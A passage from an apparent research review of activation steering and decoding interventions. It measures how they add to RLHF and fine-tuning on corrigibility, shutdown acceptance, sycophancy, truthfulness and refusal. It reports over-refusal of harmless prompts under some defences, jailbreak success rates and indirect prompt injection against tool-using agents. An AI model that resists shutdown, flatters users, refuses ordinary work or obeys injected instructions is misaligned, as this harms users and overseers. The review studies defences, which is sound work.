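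For each behaviour, they held back 50 multiple-choice questions for testing. They tested nine conditions, combining each of three steering settings (vector subtracted, no steering, vector added) with no instruction, a system prompt encouraging the behaviour, or one discouraging it. The score is the average probability that the model assigned to the answer showing the behaviour. The system prompts were blunt; the one encouraging corrigibility told the model that it was always willing to be corrected or changed by its user.

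These prompts improved on the earlier experiment, which used a few example conversations instead. Habryka had pointed out that the examples meant to discourage sycophancy seemed to increase it in the 13-billion-parameter model.

With that larger model, the paper's results for two behaviours give these effects of adding the vector:

| Behaviour and scale | No behavioural prompt | With encouraging prompt | Interaction |
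|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility, probability | +0.26 | +0.14 | −0.12 |
| Corrigibility, log-odds | +1.30 | +1.26 | −0.04 |
| Immediate reward, probability | +0.17 | +0.13 | −0.04 |
| Immediate reward, log-odds | +0.70 | +1.30 | +0.60 |

For corrigibility, the vector raised the probability about half as much with the prompt as without it, but it multiplied the odds by nearly the same factor (3.5 with the prompt and 3.7 without). A smaller gain is expected when the score is already closer to its maximum, so it is not evidence that the prompt and the vector duplicated each other's effect.

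For immediate reward, the sign of the interaction depends on the scale. With the prompt, the vector's effect seems slightly smaller in probabilities but is almost twice as large in log-odds. Reporting only one scale could therefore support a claim of either mild overlap or strong reinforcement from the same four numbers.

Neither claim would be safe, because Panickssery and colleagues published no confidence intervals for these scores, and with 50 questions an interaction of 0.04 is equivalent to the model switching its answer completely on two of them. The log-odds also come from averaged probabilities, which can distort the interaction. Still, steering clearly increased both behaviours even when the model had already been prompted to show them.

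### Steering on top of fine-tuning

To compare steering with fine-tuning, Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter chat model to choose either the answer that showed a behaviour or the opposite answer. They trained it for one pass through the 290 to 1,000 questions used to build that behaviour's vector, which took about ten minutes per behaviour on two GPUs.

The multiple-choice results are much less favourable to steering than the results with system prompts. For each behaviour, the table shows results with fine-tuning and steering both applied in the direction a developer would probably want. The paper calls the shutdown behaviour "survival instinct", but a higher score means the model accepts being shut down.

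| Desired change | Steering, no extra fine-tuning | Steering after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Less coordination with other AIs | 0.30 → 0.15 | 0.12 → 0.13 |
| More corrigibility | 0.64 → 0.91 | 0.93 → 0.95 |
| Less hallucination | 0.81 → 0.39 | 0.32 → 0.31 |
| Less preference for immediate reward | 0.75 → 0.40 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| More acceptance of shutdown | 0.34 → 0.62 | 0.82 → 0.79 |
| Less sycophancy | 0.69 → 0.54 | 0.29 → 0.33 |
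| More refusal | 0.74 → 0.89 | 1.00 → 0.99 |

Without the extra fine-tuning, steering improved all seven scores by 0.15 to 0.42. After fine-tuning, it improved two by 0.02 or less, left one unchanged and made four slightly worse.

The scores for immediate reward and refusal had already reached their limits, so they can't be used to measure what steering could add. The average for hallucination still had room to fall. Fine-tuning had reduced it to 0.32, and subtracting the vector lowered it by only another 0.01, compared with 0.42 without fine-tuning. Subtracting the vector divided the odds of a hallucinated answer by 6.7 without fine-tuning, but by only 1.05 after it. For corrigibility, the factor fell from 5.7 to 1.4. By contrast, the corrigibility system prompt had left the vector's effect on the odds almost unchanged, although that result came from the larger model.

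This looks like strong overlap, but the fine-tuned model's probabilities on individual questions may instead have been too close to 0 or 1 for a vector of moderate strength to change many answers. An average of 0.32 can come from a model that splits its probability between the right and wrong answers on every question, or from one that puts nearly all of it on the right answer for two-thirds of the questions and on the wrong answer for the rest. The second would fit the fine-tuned model's 70% accuracy on the hallucination questions. Probabilities for individual questions would show which explanation is right, but the paper gives only averages.

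Fine-tuning reached 100% accuracy for refusal, but the model trained to be sycophantic chose the sycophantic answer only 44% of the time, which is worse than guessing. In the earlier experiment, the researchers reported at least 95% for the same kind of training. The vector was also unreliable on these questions, since adding it to the ordinary chat model lowered sycophancy from 0.69 to 0.62. The multiple-choice sycophancy results are therefore a poor guide to how well steering and training combine.

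Panickssery and colleagues also tested open-ended answers, which GPT-4 scored from 0 to 10. Steering did better on these, shifting scores beyond what fine-tuning achieved in both directions for three of the seven behaviours. This is possibly because the fine-tuning examples were all multiple-choice questions, and steering vectors may carry over better than training to other kinds of prompt.

If that is right, much of steering's advantage came from training on one format and testing on another. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that they did not tune their fine-tuning carefully, and that steering would add less after better fine-tuning. The three-out-of-seven result applies to ten minutes of narrow training, so it can't be used as the chance that steering will improve a commercial model.

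In the open-ended test, adding the refusal vector after fine-tuning for refusal lowered the score. The two methods may interfere with each other, but this result is weak evidence of that because it is a single unexpected drop among many conditions, with no published uncertainty interval. Later work also suggests that the refusal vector can fail in free text even without extra fine-tuning.

### The missing base model

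Every condition used a chat model that had already been through RLHF, so the experiment cannot measure overlap between steering and RLHF.

In the missing comparison, researchers would steer Llama 2's base model and its chat version towards the same behaviour, using a vector computed from each model, and score both on the same questions. If steering shifted the base model's log-odds by 1.5 and the chat model's by 0.3, that would suggest that RLHF had already provided most of the effect.

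Panickssery and colleagues computed sycophancy vectors at every layer of the 7-billion-parameter base model and the chat model, then compared them. The similarity between the two models' vectors declined from the early layers to the late ones, except for a peak between layers 7 and 15. They took this to mean that RLHF had changed the representation of sycophancy less in that range, which includes the layers where steering worked best.

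They then swapped the vectors, steering the chat model with the base model's vector and the base model with the chat model's. An early version of the paper reports that the effect transferred only slightly, with changes too small to matter. Evidently, two vectors can be fairly similar and still differ in how well they steer.

A successful transfer would not have settled the question of overlap either. If a base-model vector still works on the chat model, RLHF has preserved a direction the model can use, but it may or may not have already pushed the model along that direction. If the vector fails, RLHF may have moved the direction, in which case a vector recomputed from the chat model could work well. Anyone who plans to reuse a vector after a new round of training should therefore test both the old vector and a recomputed one.

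### Later tests of the same method

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, repeated the refusal experiment on chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. Steering had less effect on the larger models. The curve they fitted puts the largest change at about 0.21 for the 7-billion model, 0.09 for the 13-billion model and 0.08 for the 70-billion model. Because the curve has three adjustable numbers and was fitted to only three models, it describes these models but is weak evidence for a general law.

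Ali and colleagues also found that steering away from refusal worked much better than steering towards it at all three model sizes. They hypothesize that RLHF had already pushed the models close to maximum refusal, leaving more room in the other direction. This is plausible, but some of the asymmetry may come from the scale used to measure the effect. In Panickssery and colleagues' multiple-choice results for the 7-billion-parameter model, subtracting the refusal vector lowered the score by 0.32 and adding it raised the score by 0.15. In log-odds, the shifts are 1.37 and 1.04, which are proportionally much closer. Ali and colleagues didn't include a base model, so they couldn't check whether RLHF caused the asymmetry.

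In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) replicated the study on a larger scale and supplied some of the statistics that the original lacked. He tested the same seven behaviours in both directions on four instruction-tuned models, with 68 to 300 test questions per behaviour. For each of these 56 combinations, he chose the steering layer and strength on one set of questions, then tested them unchanged on another. He also limited the acceptable loss on three tests of general ability, such as science questions and common sense.

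With lost ability limited to three percentage points, he found a usable setting for 55 of the 56 combinations. On the new questions, 48 of these still shifted the behaviour in the intended direction, with a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero, but only 40 of those 48 also stayed within the limit. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect. Steering therefore has an additional effect in models with ordinary alignment training, at least on multiple-choice questions.

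The damage was larger on abilities that the limit did not cover. Average accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by about 10 points, but each model answered only 64 problems, and most of the individual drops could have been due to chance.

Raj also tested three of the behaviours in free text, with a language model scoring each reply from 0 to 4. Subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered the average score from 2.29 to 1.35. There was no room for this kind of improvement in the 2023 experiment. The models Raj tested had been through their developers' alignment training but not extra training against sycophancy, so Greenblatt's question about a model trained specifically for that purpose remains open.

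Adding the refusal vector lowered the refusal score slightly, from 2.62 to 2.51. This difference may be due to chance, since the test used only 24 prompts per model. Still, the result means that fine-tuning may not have caused the drop Panickssery and colleagues saw after it. For hallucination, adding and subtracting the vector both raised the score, from 1.86 to about 2.08. On multiple-choice questions, the same method had been able to both increase and decrease hallucination.

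A model can score well on a sycophancy test by disagreeing more often, so a trial of steering after training should include users who are correct. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) compared CAA with vectors for sceptical personas in two instruction-tuned models. The persona vectors reduced sycophancy less than CAA did but, unlike CAA, kept the models accurate when the user was right.

Turner and Mark Kurzeja ran the closest test of Turner's prediction on a commercial model, using Gemini 1.5 at Google DeepMind. They trained steering vectors with a variant of DPO instead of averaging activations. They used 256 questions from TruthfulQA both to train a vector and to fine-tune small components added to the model.

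On an early version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, the steering vector alone raised accuracy by 16 points, fine-tuning alone by 17.8, and the two together by 19, to 93.3%. Adding the vector to fine-tuning therefore gained 1.2 points, which was less than the standard error of that gain. The error rate started at about 26%. If the two methods had prevented errors independently, the combination would have cut it to about 3%, but it left nearly 7%. The methods mostly corrected the same errors, as one might expect when both learn from the same 256 questions. Some of the remaining errors may also have come from faults in the test, since Turner and Kurzeja later judged its multiple-choice version to be low quality.

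Adding the vector to fine-tuning brought no improvement on the next version of the model. Putting the training questions in the prompt also worked better than the vector (95% against 92.6%), and the team ended the project. Turner had written in his original post that he hoped and expected steering to work as well on frontier models as it had on Llama 2. He has since added a note beside that sentence saying he was wrong.

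## Truthfulness methods on base and instruction-tuned models

Some of the largest reported gains from inference-time interventions are on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions about common misconceptions in 38 categories, such as superstitions and conspiracies. A judge marks each answer as truthful or not, and as informative or not. Informativeness matters because "I have no comment" counts as truthful, so a model could get a perfect truthfulness score by never answering. Most papers therefore report a combined score, which is either the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative answers, or the share of answers that are both.

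Sun found no such gains on a newer instruction-tuned model and suggested that instruction tuning already provides much of the benefit. Experiments comparing a base model with its tuned version only weakly support this suggestion.

### How ITI shifts attention heads

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, started from a gap they found in LLaMA-7B, an early base model from Meta. A simple classifier that read the model's activations could tell true answers from false ones, and its accuracy was about 40 points higher than the accuracy of the model's own answers. ITI tries to close this gap in four steps:

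1. Researchers turn TruthfulQA into 5,918 question-answer pairs labelled true or false. They run the pairs through the model and record the output of every attention head at the last token.
2. For each head, they train a linear classifier, called a probe, to separate true answers from false ones. Many heads do no better than guessing, while the best reached 83.3% accuracy on held-out pairs. ITI acts only on the most accurate heads, usually 48 of the 1,024 in LLaMA-7B.
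3. For each chosen head, they subtract its average output on false answers from its average output on true ones. The result, scaled to a standard length, is a direction θ, which works as a steering vector for that head alone.
4. While the model writes an answer, ITI adds this direction to the head's output at every token.

The formula for the last step is

new head output = old head output + α × σ × θ

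Here σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along θ, so α measures the shift in units of the head's normal variation. Li and colleagues used α values of 15 and 20, which shift a small part of the model by a large amount. Because the shift is the same at every token, developers can store it permanently in the model's weights, and it adds almost no computation.

### How DoLa contrasts layers

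DoLa, short for "decoding by contrasting layers", changes the output probabilities. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, relied on the idea that a model brings in much of its factual knowledge in its later layers. The last layer's conversion of activations into token probabilities also works on an earlier layer and gives a rough early prediction. At each token, DoLa computes early predictions from several layers and picks the layer whose prediction differs most from the final one. It then gives each token the score

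log(final probability) − log(early probability)

and discards any token that the final layer considers less than a tenth as likely as its first choice.

Chuang and colleagues illustrate this with Seattle and Olympia, the capital of Washington State. Suppose a question asks for the capital, and the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 40% at both the early and the final layer, while "Olympia" rises from 5% to 30%. Greedy decoding picks Seattle. DoLa scores Seattle at 0, because its probability didn't change, and Olympia at log 6, or about 1.8, so it picks Olympia. Because DoLa compares two layers of the same trained model, it doesn't directly strengthen what preference training taught, whereas comparing the trained model with the reference model does.

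### The early gains

Li and colleagues computed ITI's directions from one half of TruthfulQA and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. They tried the method on LLaMA-7B and on two chat models that other groups had made from it by instruction tuning, Alpaca and Vicuna:

| Model | Combined score without ITI | With ITI | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B (base) | 30.5% | 42.3% | 11.8 |
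| Alpaca | 32.5% | 65.1% | 32.6 |
| Vicuna | 51.5% | 74.0% | 22.5 |

ITI's effect was two to three times as large on the instruction-tuned models as on the base model, whereas overlap between ITI and instruction tuning would have made it smaller. Instruction tuning may have made the model easier to steer towards truthful answers, but the intervention was also stronger in practice on the tuned models. By a standard measure, ITI shifted Alpaca's output probabilities about twice as much as LLaMA-7B's, and Vicuna's about five times as much as LLaMA-7B's. Alpaca's starting score was also barely higher than LLaMA's, so its light instruction tuning had left most of the failures in place.

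Some of Vicuna's gain came from giving more cautious, less informative answers. Its truthfulness score rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, a larger increase than in its combined score for truthfulness and informativeness.

In these experiments, the gains from intervention overlapped most clearly with those from prompting. When Li and colleagues limited each method to 5% of the questions, ITI raised LLaMA-7B's combined score from 30.5% to 43.5%. Putting example questions and answers in the prompt, without ITI, raised it to 49.5%, and using both raised it to 51.4%. ITI therefore added 13 points without the examples and about 2 with them.

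DoLa raised the combined score for truthfulness and informativeness by 12 to 17 points on four LLaMA base models with 7 to 65 billion weights. Truthfulness alone improved for three of them. On the 33-billion model, it fell from 62.5% to 56.4%, but the combined score rose the most, from 31.7% to 49.1%, because many more answers were informative. This model replied "I have no comment" to 38% of the questions without DoLa and to only 8% with it. Chuang and colleagues listed RLHF among the things they had not explored, so their results don't show whether DoLa adds anything on top of it.

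### A large gain after RLHF

Truth Forest, a refinement of ITI, provides the comparison that was missing from the experiments on sycophancy and refusal in Llama 2. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Truth Forest*, made two changes. They recorded activations at random points within an answer as well as at its end, because a direction that recognises a finished falsehood may not be the best one for steering an answer still in progress. They also combined several perpendicular directions for each head. They then tested both the base and the chat version of Llama 2 7B:

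| Model | Combined score | Truthfulness alone | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, base | 37.5% → 56.0% | 40.8% → 74.5% | 28.5% → 33.8% |
| Llama 2-Chat | 58.6% → 76.7% | 63.0% → 84.9% | 33.7% → 39.3% |

Truth Forest raised the combined score by 18.5 points on the base model and 18.1 points on the chat model. With Truth Forest, the chat model ended 23 points short of a perfect score. It would have ended about 29 points short if RLHF and Truth Forest had prevented failures independently, so these figures show no sign that their effects overlap.

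Truth Forest multiplied the odds of a truthful answer by 4.2 on the base model and by 3.3 on the chat model, which could reflect mild overlap between steering and RLHF. The combined score gives a slightly different result because it also depends on informativeness. It is the product of the truthful and informative shares, so dividing it by the truthful share gives informativeness, which fell from about 92% to 75% on the base model but only from 93% to 90% on the chat model. RLHF may therefore have helped the model stay informative under steering.

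No question appeared in both the training and the test half, but both halves come from one benchmark and contain the same kinds of trick. Questions in one category describe a little-known person who shares a first name with a celebrity. One is about a political leader called Donald, of Polish and Danzig German ancestry. Llama 2-Chat answered Donald Trump. With Truth Forest it declined to comment, which counted as a correction. At least ten of the 14 corrections in this category also replaced a wrong answer with no comment. The prompt had also told the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was certain. A direction learned from half of these questions could make the model more cautious about the same trick in the other half without improving its recall of facts.

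Results outside TruthfulQA support this suspicion. On multiple-choice questions made from real Google searches, Truth Forest raised accuracy from 43.9% to 44.3%. ITI had done better on questions from the same source, raising LLaMA-7B's accuracy from 46.6% to 51.3%.

Interventions can add a large effect after RLHF partly because preference training often rewards qualities other than truthfulness. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) trained four base models with up to 7 billion weights on general preferences for helpful and harmless answers. Accuracy on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions fell by 25% on average, mostly during the initial instruction tuning. Meta's training, however, clearly made Llama 2-Chat more truthful than its base model. How much is left for an intervention to correct therefore depends on what the developers trained for.

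### The 2026 controlled study

Sun tested 15 methods on newer models under stricter conditions. The study covers five models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and three benchmarks, though not every combination. The main score was the share of answers that Llama-3.3-70B, the main judge, marked as both truthful and informative. With greedy decoding, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 61.1% on TruthfulQA and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 76.1%. The 2023 papers used other judges, so their scores are not directly comparable to these.

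Most of the tests used Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table gives each method's change from greedy decoding on the same questions:

| Method | Questions | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| DoLa, best of seven settings | 200 | −1.0 |
| ITI, best of four strengths | 100 | −2.0 |
| Contrastive decoding | 100 | −2.0 |
| TRACE-LD, a learned adapter | 817 | −2.0 |
| Slightly random sampling | 817 | +1.0 |
| Self-critique | 817 | +3.1 |
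| Chain-of-thought prompting | 200 | +12.0 |

TRACE-LD is a small network trained to adjust the score of each token. In self-critique, the model revises its own first answer. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model is instructed to reason step by step before it answers.

The adapter's result is the most precise of the first four, with a 95% interval of −4.9 to +1.1 points, so any benefit is probably very small. The ITI and contrastive decoding results are much less certain, since the adapter's interval ran from −13 to +5 on the first 100 questions alone. But a gain as large as ITI's 32.6 points on Alpaca would have been obvious even on 100 questions.

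Sun also found that the adapter changed about 15% of the tokens, and more than half of these were function words rather than words that carry facts. The changes were spread evenly from the beginning of an answer to the end. On HaluEval QA, which tests for made-up answers, the adapter scored 5.8 points below greedy decoding, even though its 512 training pairs came from HaluEval.

An earlier version of the adapter gained 7.5 points on TruthfulQA after training on data that included 27% of the test questions. The cause of the gain is unclear. The overlap may have contributed, but the two versions also generated their answers under different settings, and more overlap did not raise the score in a separate test with a simpler adapter.

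The contrastive decoding results show how cautious answers can raise a truthfulness score. A vague reply or a refusal makes no false claim, so it counts as truthful but uninformative. At a weight of 0.5, the method raised the share of truthful answers from 66% to 93%, but the share that were both truthful and informative fell from 59% to 57%. Sun also tested weights from 0.1 to 2.0, using 50 questions at most settings. As the weight rose, truthfulness stayed between 84% and 93% with no trend, while informativeness fell from 76% to 42% and the share of answers with both qualities fell from 66% to 40%. Truthfulness was already high at the lowest weight, and raising the weight mainly made useful answers uninformative.

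Chuang and colleagues had seen the same thing in 2023 when they contrasted the 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model with the 7-billion one. With the contrast applied, the larger model replied "I have no comment" to 63% of the questions. The prompt suggested that reply, and they suspected that the larger model followed the prompt better than the smaller one and that the contrast exaggerated this difference.

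Chain-of-thought prompting did far better than any method that altered tokens or activations. Longer answers do not explain its success, since a concise version scored 14 points above greedy decoding with answers less than half as long. On TriviaQA, the standard version gained 5.6 points. The pattern may not hold for other models. On TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 76.1% with greedy decoding, 75.5% with chain-of-thought prompting and 80.0% with the adapter. Sun does not treat these differences as effects, because the surviving records are not enough to confirm that all three scores come from the same questions.

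### The same answers under other judges

Sun later gave the stored answers to two more judges, Qwen-235B and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The adapter still showed no detectable benefit under either of them. For self-critique, the choice of judge decided whether the method seemed to help or harm. The last three columns give its change from greedy decoding in points:

| Judge | Greedy score | All revisions | Longer revisions | Shorter revisions |
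|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 61.1% | +3.1 | +7.1 | −1.0 |
| Qwen-235B | 50.9% | +2.7 | +4.2 | +1.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 39.4% | −3.9 | −7.4 | 0.0 |

The 95% intervals for the overall gain under Llama and the overall loss under Astra both exclude zero, so the reversal is unlikely to be noise from the sample of questions. The reversal comes almost entirely from the 408 revisions that were longer than the first answer, and mostly from the truthfulness score.

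The comparison also gave self-critique an advantage, because revisions could have up to 256 tokens while first answers were limited to 128. As a result, 595 of the 817 first answers stopped mid-sentence, compared with 99 of the revisions. The Llama judge may have rewarded revisions for completing answers that had been cut off. Sun suggests that a strict judge finds more to object to in a longer answer, because a single false claim makes the whole answer untruthful. There are no human labels to show which judge was right.

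The 12-point gain from chain-of-thought prompting has not been checked this way because the answers were lost. It depends on the judgement of one model, from the same Llama family as the model it judged.

### Other explanations for the missing gains

Sun writes that matched experiments and a stable scoring scale would be needed to show that instruction tuning had left too little room for improvement. The study includes the base Llama-3-8B among its five models but reports no comparison of DoLa, ITI or contrastive decoding on it, so the methods could have failed because of the new model rather than its instruction tuning.

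There is good evidence that DoLa's gains depend on the model. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested DoLa on ten models, apparently all base versions, using TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions. On one of the standard scores, which runs from 0 to 1, DoLa changed nothing for Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B or OLMo 7B, and it lowered Qwen 2 7B from 0.58 to 0.51. Only the original LLaMA and Pythia, another early model, improved clearly. LLaMA's gain was smaller than Chuang and colleagues had reported, because their multiple-choice scores left out a step that turns DoLa's contrast between layers into proper probabilities. With that step, LLaMA-7B rose from 0.41 to 0.52 instead of 0.64.

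Da Silva and colleagues think DoLa's central assumption is wrong. In the models they examined, the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers were both low in the early layers and rose sharply at the same layer, so early predictions do not help tell them apart. If DoLa fails on the base version of Llama 3 8B, its failure on the instruction-tuned version is no evidence that it overlaps with alignment training.

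Grouped-query attention, a design in which several attention heads share part of their computation, may be another cause of ITI's failure. Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025) suspect this in *REAL*, where ITI lowered the multiple-choice accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 39.5% to 30.7% on the base version and from 40.2% to 24.5% on the instruction-tuned version. Llama 3 also uses grouped-query attention, and Sun had to write his own version of DoLa because the official code did not support that design. However, Cheng, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Steering When Necessary*, got a gain of about one point from ITI on the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, so implementation details evidently matter too.

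### Gains on instruction-tuned models

Zhan and colleagues' method, REAL, keeps ITI's mean-difference vectors but changes how the heads are chosen. Instead of a linear probe, it trains a small neural network on each head's activations, which can detect more complicated differences between true and false answers. REAL raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 38.6% to 42.1%, whereas ITI had lowered it to 36.7%, so a better choice of heads was enough to make the intervention modestly helpful instead of harmful. REAL also improved both versions of Qwen2.5-7B.

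Their results add two pairs of base and aligned models, which the table shows beside the earlier pairs. The last column gives the factor by which the method multiplied the odds, first for the base model and then for the aligned one. This factor is only approximate for ITI and Truth Forest, because their combined score is a product rather than a simple share.

| Method and models | Base model | Aligned model | Change in odds |
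|---|---|---|---|
| ITI, LLaMA-7B and Alpaca | 30.5% → 42.3% | 32.5% → 65.1% | × 1.7, × 3.9 |
| ITI, LLaMA-7B and Vicuna | 30.5% → 42.3% | 51.5% → 74.0% | × 1.7, × 2.7 |
| Truth Forest, Llama 2 7B | 37.5% → 56.0% | 58.6% → 76.7% | × 2.1, × 2.3 |
| REAL, Llama 2 7B | 26.9% → 39.3% | 28.5% → 37.0% | × 1.8, × 1.5 |
| REAL, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5% → 45.6% | 40.2% → 44.4% | × 1.3, × 1.2 |

The REAL pairs suggest mild overlap between the benefits of the intervention and alignment training, and the other pairs suggest none. The intervention still helped after alignment training in every pair, so training had not already provided all of that benefit. The newest pair has the smallest gains on both the base and aligned models, which again suggests that newer models are harder to improve this way, regardless of alignment training.

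Cheng and colleagues obtained larger gains by steering only when the answer seemed to be becoming untruthful. After each token, their method estimates this risk from 24 attention heads. If the estimate passes a threshold, the method deletes the last ten tokens and regenerates them with steering, which is stronger when the estimated risk is higher. On Llama 2 7B Chat, this raised the combined score from 66.5% to 80.6%, compared with 76.1% for ITI. Truthfulness rose from 67% to 94%, while informativeness fell from 99.5% to 86%. A simpler version based on average activations kept informativeness at 95% and reached a combined score of 83.9%.

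When the method did not go back to rewrite, the combined score fell to 62.1%, below the unsteered model's, presumably because steering that starts after a false claim comes too late. The full method improved all six models that Cheng and colleagues tried, with and without instruction tuning. The same vectors also helped outside TruthfulQA, raising Llama 2 7B Chat's multiple-choice score on Google search questions from 49.5% to 59.3%, which is harder to dismiss as learned caution about one benchmark's tricks.

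*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) reports that steering also raised Llama-3-8B's combined score by about 17%, with informativeness still above 96%.

These free-text gains depend on small judge models that other researchers had fine-tuned for TruthfulQA. Two papers scored ITI on Llama 2 7B Chat with newer, general-purpose judges instead. Zhan and colleagues used GPT-5 mini, and *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) used GPT-5.1. The table compares their results with those of Cheng and colleagues:

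| Paper | Judge | Truthful, without → with ITI | Informative, without → with ITI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Fine-tuned Llama 2 models | 66.8% → 94.5% | 99.5% → 80.6% |
| *The Truth Stays in the Family* | GPT-5.1 | 56.4% → 57.6% | 25.6% → 27.8% |
| Zhan and colleagues | GPT-5 mini | 33.3% → 54.6% | 5.3% → 6.2% |

Across papers, ITI's effect on truthfulness ranges from 1 to 28 points for nominally the same method on the same model. The papers use different versions of ITI as well as different judges, so the judges don't account for the whole range. But even without ITI, the model's informativeness ranges from 5% to 99.5%, and a combined score that includes such an unstable measure can make almost any method look good or bad.

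REAL did improve both scores when GPT-5 mini graded the answers. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, truthfulness rose from 76.1% to 80.6% and informativeness from 22.7% to 39.8%, so most of the gain was in informativeness.

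## Added defences on models already trained to refuse

Safety training already teaches models to refuse harmful requests, so a defence added afterwards can only help with those a model still answers. How many it answers depends on whether the requests are plain or use a jailbreak. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tried 100 harmful goals on six chat models and counted a goal as reached if any of 36 attempts succeeded. Plain requests reached 8% of the goals on GPT-4o and 6% on Claude Sonnet 4, while the most effective jailbreak reached 98% and 60%.

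Added defences may help less on newer models. In pilot runs on the strongest commercial models, Luo and Han found attack success close to zero, so they excluded those models from their study.

The rate of harmful answers to plain requests is near zero only on some tests. Zheng, Xu and colleagues found in *Self-Guard* (2026) that Alibaba's reasoning model Qwen3-14B gave harmful answers to 1.5% of the requests in AdvBench, an early benchmark, but to 38% of those in the newer HarmBench.

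Agents, which are models that use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out tasks, have a further weakness. An attacker can hide instructions in the text those tools return, which is called indirect prompt injection. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) tested five open models on AgentDojo, a benchmark of multi-step agent tasks. The attacks succeeded in 10% to 49% of cases, although all five models had been through their developers' alignment training.

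### Detecting before steering

Applying the same intervention to every prompt can make a well-trained model too cautious. Llama 2 refused 17.8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest without added defences. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) reports that the decoding method SafeDecoding raised this to about 80%, while SafeInfer raised it only to 20.1%.

Gated steering is meant to avoid this drawback by checking whether an intervention is needed. The software measures the model's activations, usually while the model processes the prompt, and adds the steering vector only if the measurement passes a threshold. Some methods vary the strength of the vector instead of switching it on and off. Value-filtered decoding applies the same principle to output probabilities.

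A gate that steers only the prompts it flags as harmful suits a trained model because it leaves most safe answers alone, but even a small error rate matters when nearly all prompts are harmless. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested such a gate on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The gate caught 76.5% of harmful prompts, and 95.9% of the prompts it flagged were harmful. The paper's figures imply that about 39% of the test prompts were harmful and that the gate steered about 2% of the harmless ones. If only one prompt in 100 were harmful, the same gate would steer nearly three harmless prompts for every harmful one it caught.

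A gate can also fail on prompts unlike those used to set its threshold. Kwon and colleagues tested CAST, an earlier gated method, with a threshold that separated harmful from harmless prompts well in the data used to choose it. CAST steered Llama on many ordinary mathematics questions, and the model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 74.6% to 0.4%.

### AdaSteer: using the refusals that training created

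*AdaSteer* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the steering to each prompt and depends directly on alignment training. It computes a mean-difference vector for refusal from harmful requests that a model refused and harmful requests that it answered. This method could not produce a vector for a model that never refuses, because there would be no refused requests to use.

The method makes two adjustments at every layer:

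new activation = old activation + λᵣ × (refusal vector) + λ꜀ × (compliance vector)

The first adjustment pushes the model towards refusing. Its strength, λᵣ, is greater for prompts that lie further from refusal along the refusal direction. The second adjustment counteracts the first, and its strength, λ꜀, depends on a separate measurement of how much the prompt resembles harmless requests. Zhao and colleagues fitted both strengths mainly on plain requests, then tuned them on a small set of jailbreaks that were not in the final test.

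These are the results for three alignment-trained models, with attack success averaged over seven jailbreaks:

| Model | Attack success | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55% → 8% | 94% → 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 59% → 8% | 95% → 91% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 70% → 14% | 86% → 93% |

The first Llama figure is the average of the seven individual rates, because the average printed in the paper does not match them.

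AdaSteer helped most where training had failed completely. One jailbreak always succeeded against the undefended models, and AdaSteer cut its success rate to between 12% and 25%. It did not help where training already worked well. On Gemma, a jailbreak's success rate rose from 10% to 14% with AdaSteer.

Zhao and colleagues also tested ROSE, which contrasts a safe prompt with a harmful one. On Llama, it lowered average attack success from 55% to 20%. But with ROSE, Llama's answers to ordinary instructions won only 2.8% of comparisons with the undefended model's answers, where 50% would mean equal quality. Zhong and colleagues had found no such loss of quality on older models.

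AdaSteer's answers won 48% to 50% of these comparisons, but the test did not reveal a serious side effect. When Kwon and colleagues ran AdaSteer on Qwen2.5, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 82.9% to 7.4%, while on Llama-3.1 it fell by only about 3 points. A defence that does little damage to one trained model can therefore severely damage another, and a general test of answer quality may not reveal it.

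### ALTSTEER: improving refusals instead of adding more

Kwon and colleagues began with models that already refused most harmful requests. Llama-3.1 refused 93.5% of those in AdvBench, but it both refused and suggested a safe alternative in only 12.9% of cases. Their method, ALTSTEER, aims to make models do both more often.

ALTSTEER's gate compares the prompt's activations with a refusal vector at every layer and turns on steering if the average cosine similarity is above zero. ALTSTEER then adds the refusal vector, which is strongest at the start of the answer and fades as it continues, and a second vector, computed from the difference between explained refusals and curt ones, which grows stronger.

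On AdvBench, the share of answers that refused and offered an alternative rose to 79.0%, while the refusal rate stayed almost the same. Llama answered as many harmless XSTest prompts as before, and its GSM8K accuracy changed by 0.3 points.

Longer answers gave the model more chances to reveal something harmful. Across four sets of harmful requests, the share of answers that offered an alternative rose from 24.5% to 74.6%, and the share of those that contained unsafe material rose from 8.6% to 18.0%. Multiplying the two shares gives an increase in unsafe alternatives from about 2% to about 13% of all answers, which the refusal rate alone would not show. These figures are not full attack success rates, because they leave out harmful answers that offered no alternative.

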